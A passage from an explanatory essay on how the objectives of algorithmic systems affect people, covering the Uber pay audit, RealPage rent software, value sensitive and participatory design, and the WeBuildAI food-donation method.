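OpenAI has been more willing to overrule what users might choose when those users are teenagers. About 12% of American teenagers turn to chatbots for personal support, according to surveys cited by Ibrahim and colleagues. After the crises of 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents whose children show signs of planning to harm themselves, and announced age checks and a more restrictive model for minors.

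All this depends on knowing which users are teenagers. For its ads, OpenAI relies on the age users give and on a prediction of their age, so the earlier calculation of cut-offs applies. If treating a child as an adult is nine times as bad as treating an adult as a child, the company should restrict every account with more than a 10% chance of belonging to a child. Many adults would then lose features they want, some would leave, and the company would show fewer ads. OpenAI does not state its cut-off in either of its advertising announcements.

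A restricted model also has to work in the conversations that matter most, such as long exchanges and crises. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory that tested GPT-5, praised its advice but told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long exchanges, and it later said it had made them more reliable. MIT researchers found the new model much better in simulated crises, but it still faltered when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

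## When workers' pay and tenants' rent are what the system adjusts

A feed or a chatbot affects people through what it shows them, while software that sets pay on a ride-hailing app or rent for a large landlord directly determines somebody's income or housing cost. The conflict in ride-hailing is simple enough to write as a formula, because if the passenger's fare stays the same, each pound the driver loses is a pound the company gains.

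### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about machines that pursue only part of what matters. Their model has four parts:

- The attributes, *s*₁ to *s*_L, are the things the machine's designer cares about. More of each is better, and a utility function *U*(*s*) gives the overall value of any combination.
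- A resource limit, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, makes it impossible to have unlimited amounts of everything. Raising any attribute uses up some of the resource.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level, *b*.
- The machine's objective covers only *J* of the *L* attributes, with *J* < *L*. The machine keeps changing the world to push this objective as high as the limit allows.

The paper's example is a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. All four compete for users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. When the designer puts only revenue and quality into the objective, overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens with any other pair of the four.

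If the machine settles at some point, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resource for something in the objective, so it would not have settled.

That may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which it is harmful. Roughly, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Diminishing returns help to satisfy the first condition, since the last units of revenue then add little value but still use up resources. When both conditions hold, the machine eventually drives overall value below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough, and a better optimiser does not prevent this. Without the first condition, this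 guarantee fails for at least one incomplete objective.

Suppose a passenger pays £20 and a platform's software decides how much of it goes to the driver. Ignoring other costs, the rest is profit. To give both amounts diminishing returns, let the overall value be the square root of the pay plus the square root of the profit. The software's objective includes only profit.

| Driver's pay | Platform's profit | Overall value |
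|---|---|---|
| £15 | £5 | 6.11 |
| £10 | £10 | 6.32 |
| £5 | £15 | 6.11 |
| £3 | £17 | 5.86 |
| £0 | £20 | 4.47 |

The software starts at the top row and moves down. The first £5 it shifts from the driver to the platform raises the overall value, but it continues until the driver gets nothing. If the law sets a minimum of £12 a trip, the software stops there, with £8 for the platform and an overall value of 6.29. A minimum of £3 would leave the overall value lower than it was at the start. In both cases the driver gets exactly the minimum, because paying more would do nothing for the software's objective.

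Drivers would refuse to work for nothing, so pay cannot fall below the least that enough of them will accept. That amount may be well below what they need to live on.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. With a fixed fare, this would leave the software nothing to do, though a real company could still cut waste. The second is for the designer to revise the objective regularly, each time including the attributes that matter most at the time. In the example, the designer would then let profit grow to £10 and no further. This works only if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between revisions, and somebody has to monitor the attributes the objective leaves out.

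Both remedies also assume that the designer values the omitted attributes. The model has a single designer, who is worse off when those attributes fall, and the paper leaves combining several people's preferences to future work. A platform that cares about drivers' pay only as a cost has no reason to revise anything when pay falls.

### Uber's pay before and after 2023

When Uber came to the UK, it priced trips by distance and time and kept a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%, so a higher fare always meant more for the driver. In early 2023 it began introducing "dynamic pricing", which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The calculation uses the location, the time, the chance that somebody will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

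Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, examined what happened next. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, and used people's right under data protection law to a copy of the data a company holds on them. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. Fifteen drivers looked at early charts in a workshop and helped choose what the audit should measure.

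Among other things, they wanted to measure waiting time. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld the view that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available. Uber still pays them only from when they accept a trip until they drop off the passenger.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
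| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's income after driver pay, per hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and compare the year before the change with the year after. Drivers still have to pay for fuel, insurance and maintenance out of these earnings. The last row compares the period from January 2020 to February 2022 with the period from March 2023 to October 2024.

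Uber's income per hour rose by 38% even though its mean share stayed at 25%, because it now takes a larger share of expensive trips. For example, if Uber takes 25% of a £10 trip and 25% of a £40 trip, it gets £12.50. If it takes 10% of the first and 40% of the second, its average share is still 25%, but it gets £17.

In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber called some of the claims "totally false" but said that its average share had "remained stable for several years". The audit's figures for the mean share support this. In a longer statement, reported in TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber pointed out that UK drivers took home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls, if more drivers work or they work longer hours. Uber also said that drivers can see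 what a trip pays before they accept it. That is true, but the figure doesn't show them the passenger's fare.

Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole period from a year before the change to a year after, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Unpaid waiting also grew, and in most months since 2023 drivers have spent more time waiting for work than carrying passengers.

The drivers all volunteered through a group that campaigns against Uber's pay practices, so they may not represent the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK. Binns and colleagues also accept that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay, because demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time. The figures on Uber's share are firmer, because the new system varies that share.

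Their finding on predictability looks less reliable. They trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 variables, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. They take this to suggest that drivers' knowledge of which trips pay well may have stopped being useful. But a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, so something peculiar to the 2022 data may explain part of the collapse. By 2024, a model trained on the previous year's trips predicted pay well again, and drivers could presumably relearn the patterns too.

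### Workers who pooled their records

A driver who has a bad month can't tell whether the cause is the algorithm, the season or luck. Delivery workers for Shipt, an American grocery-delivery app, had the same problem a few years earlier. As Binns and colleagues recount, Dana Calacci worked with non-profit worker groups to build the Shipt Calculator, a tool that tracked workers' pay and shared the combined figures. Calacci and Alex Pentland, then both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in 2022 that a new pay algorithm had affected workers unevenly, much as Uber's later did. The tool directly inspired parts of the Uber audit.

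Neither group of workers saw the company's objective. They measured its effects, which can show that pay has changed and for whom, but not whether anyone intended the change. Measuring pay does not change the formula, but it gives organisers evidence to bargain with and can influence the law. FairFare, a similar project in the United States, helped to shape a Colorado statute that requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it. Enforcement began in February 2025, according to *FareShare* (2025), a paper about another tool for labour organisers. The EU's Platform Work Directive also requires platforms to inform workers about automated systems that affect their earnings.

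Around the start of 2025, Uber began showing UK drivers its average share for the week. In the example of the £10 and £40 trips, that average would be 25% under both systems if every trip counted equally, so drivers would need figures for each trip to see the difference.

### Would equal treatment help?

Researchers who worry about unfair algorithms often check whether outcomes are equal across groups, such as whether men and women earn the same. Overdorf and colleagues object that this check takes the system's goal for granted, and their objection applies beyond Uber's wages. A lender, for example, could pass this check by tuning its credit model so that every group gets its share of sub-prime loans. They also object to treating bad objectives as accidents of design, because the company may have chosen the objective on purpose, a possibility that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves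 out.

The £20 fare example supports them. If the law requires equal pay for two groups of drivers but sets no minimum, the software can comply by paying both groups nothing. With a £12 minimum, it pays both groups £12, as it would have done without the equal-pay rule.

Uber's real figures lead to the same conclusion. Average hourly pay among the 114 long-serving drivers fell from £18.52 to £17.07. If the new system had cut everyone's pay equally, each driver would have lost £1.45 an hour, including the 21 who actually gained, and a check for unequal losses would have found nothing wrong.

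Equality checks can still be useful. If a platform pays one group £9 and another £15, a rule against the gap may well raise the lower figure, although the platform could also comply by cutting the higher one. Overdorf and colleagues mention other standards, such as making the worst-off people in a system as well off as possible. For drivers, that standard would address the level of pay as well as the gaps.

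They assert in a short position paper that Uber minimises wages, but the audit found that on some trips Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid Uber. A company trying to minimise pay on every trip would never do that, but one maximising its overall profit might, to keep passengers and drivers from leaving.

Overdorf and colleagues want people to have ways to push back from outside the company. Uber drivers have already tried this by switching off their apps together, so that the software detected a shortage and raised prices. The tactic helps drivers only if higher fares raise their pay, which dynamic pricing no longer guarantees.

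### Shorter waits, and who pays for them

The argument for flexible prices is that they help the people who most need a car get one sooner when there is a shortage. On a wet Saturday night, more people want cars than there are drivers nearby. At a fixed fare, some passengers get a car by luck and the rest wait. If the fare goes up, people who can easily walk or take a bus will do so, and if pay goes up too, more drivers will come out to work.

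Because Uber sets fares and drivers' pay separately, it can pay extra for a trip that drivers would otherwise refuse without charging that passenger more. The trips on which Uber lost money fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Uber's chief executive has also told investors that the company wants to get better at "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on drivers' preferences and behaviour. That could mean finding a driver who is happy to head towards the airport. It could also mean finding the driver who will accept £9 when others want £11, which would push each driver's pay towards the lowest amount they would accept. The audit cannot distinguish between these two kinds of matching.

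Drivers in the workshop thought passengers were getting cars more quickly, but attributed this to the number of drivers waiting for work. Short waits for passengers require idle drivers nearby, and Uber does not pay drivers while they wait. "They have no cost, but we have cost," one driver said. The audit measured drivers' waiting times but not passengers', so it provides no basis for weighing one against the other.

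Better matching could in principle shorten both. One driver suggested that Uber advise people which hours to work, and Binns and colleagues argue that demand is predictable enough for a service to offer set hours in advance. If Uber had to pay for waiting time, it would have a financial reason to build such a tool. It might also limit how many drivers can log in at once, and some would then lose the flexibility that Uber says they value.

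### Rents

In housing, the tenant pays but is not the software company's customer. RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords software that recommends what rent to charge. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) includes a complaint that describes two of its products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, which landlords used for about 3 million homes. The complaint contains allegations that no court has tested at trial, but much of it quotes the company's own documents. According to the complaint, the software worked like this:

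1. Each night it forecast how many flats of each layout would fall vacant and how many people would apply for them.
2. It compared actual lettings with the forecast and recommended a new rent if the two differed. If they matched but competitors' rents had moved, it recommended following them.
3. It estimated how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent. From this it worked out how far the rent could rise while still meeting the target for leases, or how little it could fall while keeping occupancy on target.
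4. It adjusted the price of each flat for things like the view, how long the flat had stood empty, and when the new lease would end.

Occupancy thus worked much like a guardrail metric. The aim was the highest rent that would still keep the building full enough to meet the landlord's target. Whether tenants could afford the rent affected the calculation only through the risk of empty flats.

The software also had a floor, but that floor protected landlords. It would not recommend a rent below the bottom of the local market range, though it could go above the top. It raised the price of leases that would end when too many others did, but never cut the price of those ending in a quiet period. A property manager could accept all the recommendations at once but had to justify each refusal in writing.

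The legal case centred on the use of competitors' data. Suppose a landlord has 100 flats and lets 97 of them at $1,500 a month, which brings in $145,500. If she alone raises the rent to $1,600, some tenants move across the road, she lets 90 flats and her income falls to $144,000. If the landlords across the road raise their rents too, she might let 95 and earn $152,000. Competition keeps her rent at $1,500. RealPage often told landlords that "a rising tide raises all ships". The Justice Department alleged that RealPage weakened competition between landlords by using their confidential leases in its recommendations to their rivals, and that the landlords knew this.

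RealPage denied wrongdoing and said that it often recommends lower rents when supply and demand call for them (Real Estate News, 2025). The complaint partly supports this, since it quotes RealPage telling landlords that the software stops them from holding rents too high while they lose tenants. A lower rent that fills an empty flat benefits both landlord and tenant. But in the same passage RealPage boasts of "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", even in a falling market. The company also told landlords that they could outperform competitors by 2–7%, a sales claim that does not measure how much more tenants paid.

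The department sued in August 2024, together with several states, and later added six property managers. It announced a settlement with RealPage in November 2025. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the main terms:

- With narrow exceptions, the software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least twelve months old and does not come from a lease still in force.
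- Any limit on rent changes must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord must set it individually.
- RealPage may not obstruct landlords who want to reject a recommendation.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years.

A judge in North Carolina has since approved the deal, according to WSOC-TV. The deal did not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing, and Rico (2025) reported that the company would pay no damages.

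Critics and landlords' lawyers agree that the settlement leaves a lot in place. Hepner, a critic quoted by Common Dreams, called it a "sham" because landlords can still fix prices using public data. The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on "mostly with business as usual". That undersells the changes, since the settlement removes data on rivals' current leases, which the government considered the most harmful information. But the terms still let RealPage seek the highest revenue for each landlord. They rely on competition to hold rents down, which works better in a city with many empty flats than in one with few.

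Other cases resulted in larger payments. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved nearly $360 million in settlements for renters in October 2026. Several states are still pursuing their own claims and have asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal has made those claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

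## Participatory design and value sensitive design, step by step

Uber's drivers and RealPage's tenants could only measure the effects of an objective that somebody else had already chosen, or go to court over it. Participatory design is a set of methods for involving the people a system affects earlier, when they can help decide what it does. It began in Scandinavian workplaces, where workers already had some power over the organisation that was buying the computers.

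### What the unions had

In the early 1970s Kristen Nygaard, a Norwegian computer scientist, began working with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union on the systems employers were bringing into factories. The union wanted its members to understand these systems well enough to bargain over them. Norwegian unions and employers later signed "data agreements", which gave workers a right to information about planned systems and let them elect a shop steward for data. In Sweden, the Co-determination Act of 1976 required employers to negotiate with the union before making major changes at work.

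A Swedish employer could usually introduce a system even if the talks failed. But the workers heard about it beforehand, and the employer would have to negotiate with their union again in the next wage round.

In the 1980s, some projects moved from bargaining over systems to designing them. In the UTOPIA project, researchers and Nordic graphic workers designed tools for laying out newspaper pages. They used cheap mock-ups, some made of cardboard, so that typesetters could try out a way of working before anyone wrote the software.

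According to Ekstrand and colleagues, decision-making power was the central idea in participatory design until the mid-1990s. Even then, researchers kept much of this power. A project leader might choose the values, the team and the budget, while ordinary participants influenced the design mainly by trying prototypes and changing the designers' minds. Over time, attention also shifted from employees to customers.

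Product designers adopted the workshops and prototypes but could not adopt the bargaining rights. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, note that co-design, a close relative of participatory design, usually lacks its political side and focuses on particular products. A typesetter in the UTOPIA project had a union's support, whereas a customer at a design workshop normally comes alone, at the company's invitation, and has no say in what happens to her suggestions afterwards. She can stop buying the product, but a tenant whose landlord uses pricing software does not have that option.

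Some critics call it "pseudo-participation" when people only choose between, or rate, options that the designers have prepared. By that standard, giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up hardly counts as participation.

### Three kinds of investigation

Value sensitive design, which dates from the 1990s, leaves more of the work to the designer than participatory design does. The designer identifies the people a technology affects, studies what they value and builds those values into its technical features. A value here is anything a person or group considers important in life, though the method focuses mainly on values with moral weight, such as privacy and fairness.

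*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by the method's founders, Friedman, Kahn and Borning, divides the work into conceptual, technical and empirical investigations, which a team repeats and revises. One of its examples concerns cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser.

1. In a conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the design affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. For cookies the value was informed consent, which the researchers broke down into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement.
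2. In a technical investigation, the team examines how a technology helps or hinders those values, or builds a better one. The researchers checked five years of the Netscape and Internet Explorer browsers against their criteria. Users had gained more control, but in 1999 both browsers still accepted every cookie by default. The researchers then redesigned Mozilla, an open-source browser, so that each new cookie appeared in a sidebar where the user could click on it.
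3. In an empirical investigation, the team observes or questions people. Trials of the new browser led the researchers to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face constant requests for consent may start to accept or refuse by rote.

The last problem is familiar to anyone who has clicked through one cookie banner after another. It also shows why the team has to repeat the process, since the trials changed the researchers' original definition of consent.

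Direct stakeholders use a system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are everyone else it affects. Designers of electronic medical records, for example, have often thought carefully about insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but too little about patients' privacy. In one project, researchers gave office workers without a window a live video view of a public plaza. The people crossing the plaza were indirect stakeholders, so the researchers surveyed 750 of them. More women than men were worried about being on camera.

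Designers also have their own values, which Friedman and colleagues recommend separating from the stakeholders' values. The team behind UrbanSim, which simulates how a city might grow under different policies, committed to fairness, accountability and democracy. The team took no side between residents who wanted affordable housing and those who wanted room for businesses, and let each group choose its own measures for judging a plan. These choices affected the model, because some residents cared about walkable neighbourhoods, and simulating walking requires a much finer map than simulating only cars.

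### Writing down the tensions

Once a team knows what people value, it looks for design choices that serve one value but undermine another. Chen and Zhu (2018), in *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design*, did this for a tool that draws a class's online discussion as a network, with well-connected students in the middle and quiet ones at the edge. The drawing lets a teacher quickly see who is dropping out, but it shows the rest of the class too. Chen and Zhu saw a tension between the tool's usefulness and students' privacy, autonomy and sense of belonging. They suggested letting students hide their names from classmates, though this would make the tool somewhat less useful. They did this analysis without asking any students, and they call their suggestions tentative.

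Value sensitive design also has a rule of thumb for settling tensions, known as value dams and flows. A dam is a strong objection to an option, even from a small share of stakeholders, and it rules the option out. A flow is a favourable reaction from enough stakeholders, and it counts towards adopting the option. If most users of a fitness app like public leaderboards but a few strongly object to them, the designer drops the leaderboards.

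### A recruiting tool for Wikipedia

*Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) follows one system through the whole design process. Volunteers on Wikipedia form groups called WikiProjects to improve articles on a subject such as medicine or military history. Wikipedia once had more than 2,100 of these groups, but by July 2017 only 506 were active, and few of those had more than ten active members. The researchers wanted to build software that would find suitable recruits.

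They identified three stakeholders: newcomers, the organisers of WikiProjects, and Wikipedia as a whole. For the first and last of these they relied on earlier research. For the organisers, they posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 projects, and 59 members of 17 projects answered. They recorded the results in a table, which looks roughly like this:

| Design choice | Newcomers | Organisers | Wikipedia as a whole |
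|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit people with some experience | + find collaborators and topics | + adapt and contribute quickly | + keeps active editors |
| Recruit beginners | + find help and mentors | − not the most productive recruits | + slows the loss of editors |
| Match people by interest | + find topics they like | + reliable contributors | |
| Match people by relationships | + find familiar collaborators | − perhaps less productive | |

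Another conflict was over automating invitations. The software could have sent them itself, but organisers wanted to choose whom to invite, and one objected to a plan to "coldly spam invites by algorithm". Automatic invitations were a value dam, meaning a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose, so the researchers dropped the idea.

They dealt with the first conflict in the table by ranking beginners (5 to 99 edits) separately from people with 100 to 999 edits, so that the experienced candidates could not crowd out the others. For the second, they built four matching algorithms, two based on interests and two on relationships, and showed organisers some candidates from each. One of the relationship algorithms measures how far two people's editing overlaps:

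similarity = shared articles / (√articles edited by A × √articles edited by B).

If a newcomer has edited 25 articles and a member 100, and they have 10 in common, the score is 10/(5 × 10) = 0.2. If the member had edited 400 articles, the score would be 0.1. Without the division, a member who edits everything would seem to match everybody.

The researchers sent out four batches of recommendations over six months and revised the software after the first two. Organisers complained that some candidates had a history of vandalism, so the researchers screened out anyone whom Wikipedia had blocked, banned or warned. They raised the amount of recent editing that counted as an interest in the subject. They also removed two algorithms whose reasoning confused some organisers, and later restored one. The one they left out looked for newcomers who had already exchanged messages with members.

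Sixteen organisers used the tool and sent 100 invitations. Because the tool ranked beginners and experienced candidates separately, organisers invited both at about the same rate (32% and 34%), as the researchers had hoped. Newcomers' editing normally falls off fast, and the invitations slowed this only among experienced candidates. Their edits to the project's articles fell by 19% within two weeks if an organiser invited them and by 62% if nobody contacted them. Beginners' edits fell by just over 80% either way.

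Some of the benefit to experienced candidates may come from organisers picking the most promising people. The result for beginners is more worrying, because Wikipedia as a whole most needed to keep beginners. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the beginners were too new to make use of an invitation, and one wrote back that they couldn't find the project's page. The initial survey had questioned only members of existing projects. Talking to a few beginners at that stage might have suggested sending them to a help forum first, as the researchers later proposed.

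### What Wikipedia's quality scores leave out

The recruiting tool ranked people with fairly simple rules, whereas ORES uses machine learning to predict whether an edit to Wikipedia is damaging. Other software uses its scores to help volunteers decide which edits to check. In *Keeping Community in the Loop*, Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020) studied ORES with the same approach, interviewing sixteen people, among them staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, volunteer programmers and seven editors. They expected different groups to want different things but found no obvious conflicts between the groups. The interviewees broadly shared five values: less work for volunteers, human judgement as the final authority, support for different ways of working, a welcome for newcomers and other diverse editors, and trust.

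These values conflicted with each other. Aaron Halfaker, who created ORES and co-wrote the study, had trained it only on changes to articles and not on how other people had responded to an editor, such as past warnings, because he did not want the software to use people's "rap sheets". But warnings are informative, and he estimated that leaving them out almost doubled the number of edits that volunteers have to review. A company that judged the model on accuracy or labour costs would probably have included the warnings.

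The choice gives newcomers limited protection. ORES uses an editor's experience and registration status, and most poor edits come from new or unregistered people, so it may still learn to rate edits from these groups as more likely to be bad. Smith and colleagues suggest letting programmers request a version of the model that minimizes errors about newcomers while keeping overall error below 10%. Overall accuracy would then serve as a guardrail metric. The study made such recommendations but did not rebuild the model.

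A good decision about the model can also fail to carry over to the software that uses it. A volunteer on Spanish Wikipedia built a bot that undid any edit that ORES scored as more likely than not to be vandalism. At the default settings, the bot was wrong three times out of four, and it ran for weeks because the community couldn't turn it off. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), a study of software that assigns pupils to schools, argues more generally that a technology may support a value in theory but fail to uphold it in use.

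### Arnstein's ladder

Neither method guarantees the people it consults any particular amount of power. Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation in the US housing department, set out the usual scale for measuring that power in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). The bottom two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are tokenism, because people may hear and be heard but cannot make anyone act on their views. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give people real power over the decision.

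| Rung | What people can do | An example with software |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Learn what the organisation has decided | Uber shows British drivers its average share of the week's fares |
| Consultation | Give opinions that the organisation may ignore | Facebook asks users which posts are "bad for the world" |
| Partnership | Negotiate and share decisions | WikiProject organisers block automatic invitations and choose whom to invite |
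| Citizen control | Run the project themselves | African language researchers form a collective to build and test their own systems |

Delgado and colleagues found that most AI projects calling themselves participatory only consult people. In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue for partnership with affected communities throughout a project, starting with deciding what counts as a good result. They reason that a system which maximises total benefit can look like progress while it harms a minority, and that outsiders may not notice the harm.

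A project can be on different rungs of Arnstein's ladder for different groups. The recruiting tool project came close to a partnership with organisers but gave beginners little influence over the design. A higher rung is not always better for everyone. If the users who campaigned to save GPT-4o had controlled the decision, they would have kept it running, whatever the risk to people in a mental health crisis. Arnstein was writing about residents dealing with city hall, and her ladder is less helpful when the affected people disagree with each other.

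### Which value should win

Value sensitive design offers little help with such disagreements, which is one of the main criticisms of it. Friedman and colleagues ask whether a moral value such as privacy should outweigh a preference about appearance, but they leave the answer to each project. In the Wikipedia examples, the designers of the recruiting tool used warnings to exclude people, while Halfaker, who co-wrote the recruiting study, refused to use them in the other tool. Both decisions are defensible, since inviting a colleague is different from judging an edit, but a designer who made the opposite choice in either case could have cited the community's values just as sincerely.

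Zhu and colleagues reply that the method is meant to make progress and doesn't need a complete theory of justice. A designer can see that one version is better than another without ranking every value, and a written record of the tensions lets other people challenge the choice. This is a good answer when some option is acceptable to everyone, as it was when organisers kept control of invitations, but it is much weaker when one side's gain is the other's loss. With a fixed £20 fare, drivers will object strongly to lower pay and the company to lower profit, and if each objection is a dam, every change is ruled out.

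### Who counts as a stakeholder

A team has to know whose objections count before it can weigh them. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* that the method's definition of a stakeholder is both too wide and too narrow. They imagine software that judges consult at sentencing to predict whether a convicted person will reoffend.

A judge is a stakeholder because he uses the software. The owner of a for-profit prison is one too, because he earns more if the predictions are too high and judges lock up more people. If designers should value every stakeholder's perspective, they should value his, which seems absurd. But a legislator may have no contact with the software and be unaffected by it. To rule out any contact or effect, Ajmani and colleagues imagine a "divine alien legislator" whom the people of Earth have elected but who lives light-years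 away and is indifferent to the outcome. The definition excludes this legislator even though it has a legitimate claim to a say.

A defender of the method could say that designers can listen to the prison owner without obeying him. They may even need to hear from him to learn who will press for harsher predictions. In practice, designers also narrow the list to "key" stakeholders, those the technology affects significantly. But Ajmani and colleagues point out that this leaves the choice to the designer's intuition, and designers have left out vulnerable people before.

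They test two changes to the wide definition of who counts. The first, taken from research on organisations, counts only people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. This excludes the prison owner, who has no contract, and includes the legislator. The second keeps the wide definition but gives priority to marginalised groups, so a defendant from a racial minority comes before the prison owner.

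Ajmani and colleagues note that the prison owner is not a paying client. Under the first repair, his perspective would count again if he bought the software, because he would then have a contract. This is awkward for commercial software, since most AI companies have contracts with their customers and none with the bystanders their products affect. The bystanders would depend entirely on the moral half of the test, which people dispute. The second repair would deal with the prison owner even if he paid, but it would do less for the residents of a street that Waze fills with traffic, because they may not belong to any marginalised group.

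### Whether the designer is free to act

Even after a team has found the right people and agreed on what matters, it needs permission to change the product. This was less of an obstacle in the best-known successes. Mozilla's code was open, so researchers could rewrite the browser without asking anyone who sold advertising. Wikipedia has no shareholders, and Zhu and colleagues owned the tool they were improving.

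Friedman and colleagues touch on the commercial problem in passing. Boeing staff told them that engineers might like to build aircraft without passenger windows, since windows cost money and increase fuel consumption. An empirical investigation could establish that passengers care about the view, but not how much an airline should pay for it. If enough passengers would refuse to fly without windows, the airline's interest coincides with theirs and the windows stay, so the method matters most when passengers care about the view but would buy the ticket anyway.

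Facebook's experiment with posts that were "bad for the world" is close to a case of this kind. Staff built users' opinions into the ranking, much as a value sensitive designer would, but the company weakened the change when visits fell. The fall in visits acted as a value dam, although no stakeholder had objected. If a company will accept almost no loss on its main metric, a team can act on what it learns about people's values only when doing so barely lowers that metric.

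Hiring software has a similar structure. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) starts from job seekers' complaints about unfairness and concludes that existing tools for fair hiring cover too few kinds of discrimination and too few stages of the process. Vendors could broaden that coverage, but employers normally pay for the software, and a vendor whose customers mainly want to fill posts quickly has little reason to spend money on doing so.

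Defenders of the method can reply that its empirical investigations can cover a company's own incentives and reward structures, which Friedman and colleagues list among the things to study. A team that understands these may find a change that costs little. *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022), which applies the method to commercial recommenders, cites earlier work in which it helped ease conflicts between stakeholders in a corporation's groupware, the software its people use to work together. Delgado and colleagues report that some practitioners also tell managers that participation makes products more profitable, and where that is true, the designer needs no special freedom.

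A better investigation will not help much when an organization is unwilling to disclose how its system works. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that companies and government agencies may deliberately hide how their algorithms make decisions, and they say that only legislation can deal with this. The Norwegian metalworkers had begun from the same position, since their employers had no duty to tell them anything about a new system until the unions won an agreement requiring it.

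## Turning participants' judgements into an objective

An organisation that agrees to share a decision still has to turn people's views into something a computer can maximise. In the Wikipedia projects, the designers read what people had told them and decided what the software should do. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to leave less of this to the designers. Their method fits a small model to each participant's judgements, then uses the models' outputs as the participants' votes on every decision.

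They built it with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers call the charity when they have food about to expire, a dispatcher chooses a non-profit organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handles more than a hundred donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient or came to mind, and a fifth of the organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to share the food more fairly but worried that sending more of it to poor areas could mean longer trips for volunteers, because donors are often in wealthier areas.

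### From pairs of deliveries to a model of each person

The participants were three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Over a year, they went through these steps:

1. The researchers chose eight factors that people had often mentioned in earlier interviews and for which they had reliable data. These included travel time, the poverty rate in the area an organisation serves, and the number of weeks since its last donation.
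2. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of made-up recipients and said which should get the donation. Thirteen people later answered another 50 to 100.
3. The researchers fitted a model to each person's answers.
4. Participants also wrote their own rules, giving points for each factor.
5. The researchers showed participants both models without saying which was which, and went through the cases where the two disagreed. Each participant then picked one. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rules.

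The fitted model scores each possible recipient with a weighted sum of the factors. Suppose one volunteer's answers imply a weight of −0.04 for each minute of driving and +0.05 for each percentage point of poverty. A pantry 10 minutes away in an area with 10% poverty scores −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1. A kitchen 35 minutes away in an area with 50% poverty scores −1.4 + 2.5 = 1.1. This volunteer will accept an extra 1.25 minutes of driving for each extra percentage point of poverty.

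People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds some random variation to each score. In the lecture *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026), one of the researchers, gives the amount of variation for the food charity. With that amount, the volunteer would choose the kitchen about 84% of the time when its score is 1 higher. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the person's actual answers most likely.

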